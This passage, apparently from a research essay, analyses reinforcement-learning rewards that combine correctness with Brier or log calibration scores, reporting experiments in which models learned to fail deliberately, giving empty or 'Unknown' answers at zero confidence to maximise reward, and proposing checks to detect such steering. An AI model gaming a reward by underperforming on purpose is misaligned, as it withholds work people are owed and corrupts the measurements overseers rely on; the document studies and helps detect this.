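Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. Their reward is

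Y − (F − Y)²

which is 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. The model states F after its answer, so this is a retrospective forecast, but the reward affects how the model answers as well as what it forecasts.

They prove that, for any answer, the forecast with the highest average reward is the answer's true chance of being correct. They also prove that, among answers with calibrated forecasts, the one most likely to be correct earns the most on average. If the chance of success is p, a calibrated forecast earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. A certain failure with a forecast of 0 earns 0 points, so the model does better by trying whenever it has any chance of success.

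The guarantee depends on the size of the calibration term. With the log score at equal weight, a calibrated attempt earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. Failing on purpose and forecasting 0 earns 0, so it pays more on every task below that level. Applied to the 100 tasks, with 50 certain successes and 50 even chances, the rewards give these expected totals:

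| Reward | Try everything | Fail the second group | Failing pays if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier | 62.5 | 50 | Never |
| Correctness and double Brier | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Correctness and log | 40.3 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Brier only | −12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Log only | −34.7 | 0 | 1 |

A larger reward for correctness doesn't fully repair the log score. The log penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0, so for any finite reward, some tasks are hard enough that failing pays. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough. (The last step of the printed proof leaves out the reward for correctness and reverses a sign, but the result is right.)

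### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues generalise this result. They write f(c) for the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. A reward never favours deliberate failure, and makes calibrated forecasts optimal, if and only if:

- f never falls as confidence rises, and g never rises.
- The two change at rates that satisfy c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0, so that a model gains nothing by moving its forecast away from its true chance of success.
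- At the lowest possible confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

These conditions allow other strategies to do as well as calibration with full effort. For example, the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one meets the conditions but gives the model no reason to state any particular confidence. If f and g are also strictly monotonic, calibration with full effort is the only best strategy.

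The last condition is the easiest to check. At a confidence of 0, Damani and colleagues' reward is 0 for both correct and wrong answers, so it barely meets the condition. With the Brier term doubled, the reward is −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails the condition.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz rule proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above t. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is like taking this quiz at every threshold at once, answering wherever t is below 0.7 and declining elsewhere. Averaging the quiz score over thresholds, with any set of weights, gives a reward that meets the conditions. Damani and colleagues' reward is the average with weight 2(1 − t). Declining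 scores 0 at every threshold, so a model can't gain by giving up on a question.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search for information. They argue that the tie at a confidence of 0 may make learning depend too much on the training data. One of their alternative rewards gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. Agents trained with this reward had accuracy competitive with that of agents trained on correctness alone. But the reward has separate weights for the calibration of correct and wrong answers, and it is proper only if the two weights are equal. If the weight for correct answers is twice the weight for wrong ones, an agent with an even chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 0.67.

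### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They separately trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, combined reward | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, combined reward |
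|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, as the theorem suggests. AUROC on HotpotQA also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model did more than learn its average success rate.

They then took the model already trained for correctness and trained it further with the Brier score alone as the reward. Its accuracy fell to 0%. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer (the analysis and the stated confidence), the reward could no longer change how the model answered. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

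The log score gave mixed results. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Training on correctness plus the log score reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 34.4% for correctness plus the Brier score. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score still reached 59.5% accuracy. Training may not find and reinforce a strategy of failing, even when the reward favors it.

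Tan and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, with a range of rewards and measured accuracy by difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified again leaves out passages, and a question is harder when answering it requires the missing ones.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
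|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With calibration as the only reward, accuracy never exceeded 0.03% on any dataset or difficulty level. When the reward for correctness was too small, the results varied. On HotpotQA-Modified, the log version lost 68% of its correct answers on easy questions and 90% on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. During training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

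But the theory doesn't predict all of this. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both of the unsafe combined rewards led to total collapse, even on easy questions that the model could solve about half the time. On hard BigMath questions, accuracy barely fell with the double Brier term, although the average success rate was well below 0.5. This may be because the average combines questions the model nearly always solves with others it almost never solves, so giving up on the second group would lose few correct answers. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the behaviour appears.

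Tan and colleagues made the log score safe in practice by giving it a smaller weight. They divided the log term by ln 202, or about 5.3, and the lowest confidence their models could state was 1/202. A correct answer at that confidence therefore earned at least as much as a wrong one. Accuracy stayed close to that of models trained on correctness alone.

All these models were small, and Damani and colleagues suspect that model size affects whether the behaviour appears. The experiments still show that a model can learn to steer through training, without anyone telling it to fail.

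### Checking accuracy alongside calibration

The simplest check is to report accuracy next to calibration and compare the accuracy with a suitable baseline. For a model trained to be calibrated, the best baseline is the same model trained only to be correct, as in the tables above. Anyone who trains agents to forecast their own success, as Hathidara did, should report this comparison. For the 100 tasks, the comparison would show 50 successes where 75 were possible.

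The comparison should separate easy tasks from hard ones. Tan and colleagues point out that a model could learn to fail some questions while its overall accuracy rises because it improves on the rest. Difficulty should be measured using the baseline model or other models, since tasks that a model fails on purpose would look hard if judged by its own results.

Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than steering, so a drop is a reason to read the answers but doesn't prove that the model steered. In one of Damani and colleagues' experiments, a version trained on mathematics with extra examples of uncertainty analysis scored 43.8% on other subjects, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-only version. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Tan and colleagues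 tested a reward that meets all their conditions but cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53.1% to 33.1%.

The check can also miss steering. If a model gives up only on tasks it had a 2% chance of solving, its accuracy hardly changes. Whether giving up on such tasks is a fault depends on the use. An operator who can pass the task to a stronger model may prefer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to a long attempt that almost certainly fails. Outsiders usually can't run the check on a commercial model, because they don't have a version trained only for correctness.

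### Comparing attempts with and without the forecast

A researcher can measure the effect of the stated number by collecting forecasts in separate conversations, then including them in the model's context when it attempts a random half of the tasks. The slope is L without the forecast in context and k + (1 − k)L with it. The difference, k(1 − L), is positive if the model steers towards its forecasts.

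Comparing only the two overall success rates can miss a strong influence. Under drift, the forecast changes the average success rate by k times the difference between the average forecast and the average of p. If the forecasts are right on average, this change is 0 even when k is large, because increases in success on some tasks cancel decreases on others.

Comparing the slopes avoids this problem but requires a lot of data. If p has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.14, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, and k is 0.5, the slopes differ by only 0.12. The researcher would need about 9,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even when running every task both ways. If the forecasts equal p exactly, the slopes are the same for every value of k.

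### Assigning forecasts at random

A more powerful design replaces the model's own forecast with a randomly assigned one. The researcher puts a statement such as "I estimate a 90% chance of success" in the model's context for a random half of the tasks, and the same statement with 10% for the other half. The assigned forecast is unrelated to difficulty, so the slope of success on it is k.

| True k | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
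|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 1,200 |

These sample sizes follow from the drift formula, with success rates near one half, and not from experiments on language models.

The estimate of k can also be used to correct the ordinary slope, beta. Without the influence, the slope would have been L = (beta − k) / (1 − k). If beta is 0.8 and the experiment gives a k of 0.5, L is 0.6.

Assigned forecasts may not affect a model in the same way as its own. The model may ignore an implausible one, such as a 10% chance of success on an obviously easy task. In ordinary use, the context may also contain the model's reasoning for its forecast, which could itself affect the outcome. The forecast's influence may also work only downward, since a low forecast can reduce effort but a high one can't supply missing ability. Adding a third group of tasks with no stated forecast would show whether it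 does.

Neither experiment would detect steering in the 100-task example if the model had learned to fail the second group whether or not a forecast was in its context. The model only needs to recognise the same tasks when it forecasts and when it attempts them, so keeping the forecast and the attempt in separate conversations doesn't rule out steering. Separating them sets k to 0, but the model still forecasts 0 for those tasks and fails them. Detecting this requires a measure of what the model could have done, such as the success rate of an earlier version or of the same model after further training on correctness alone.
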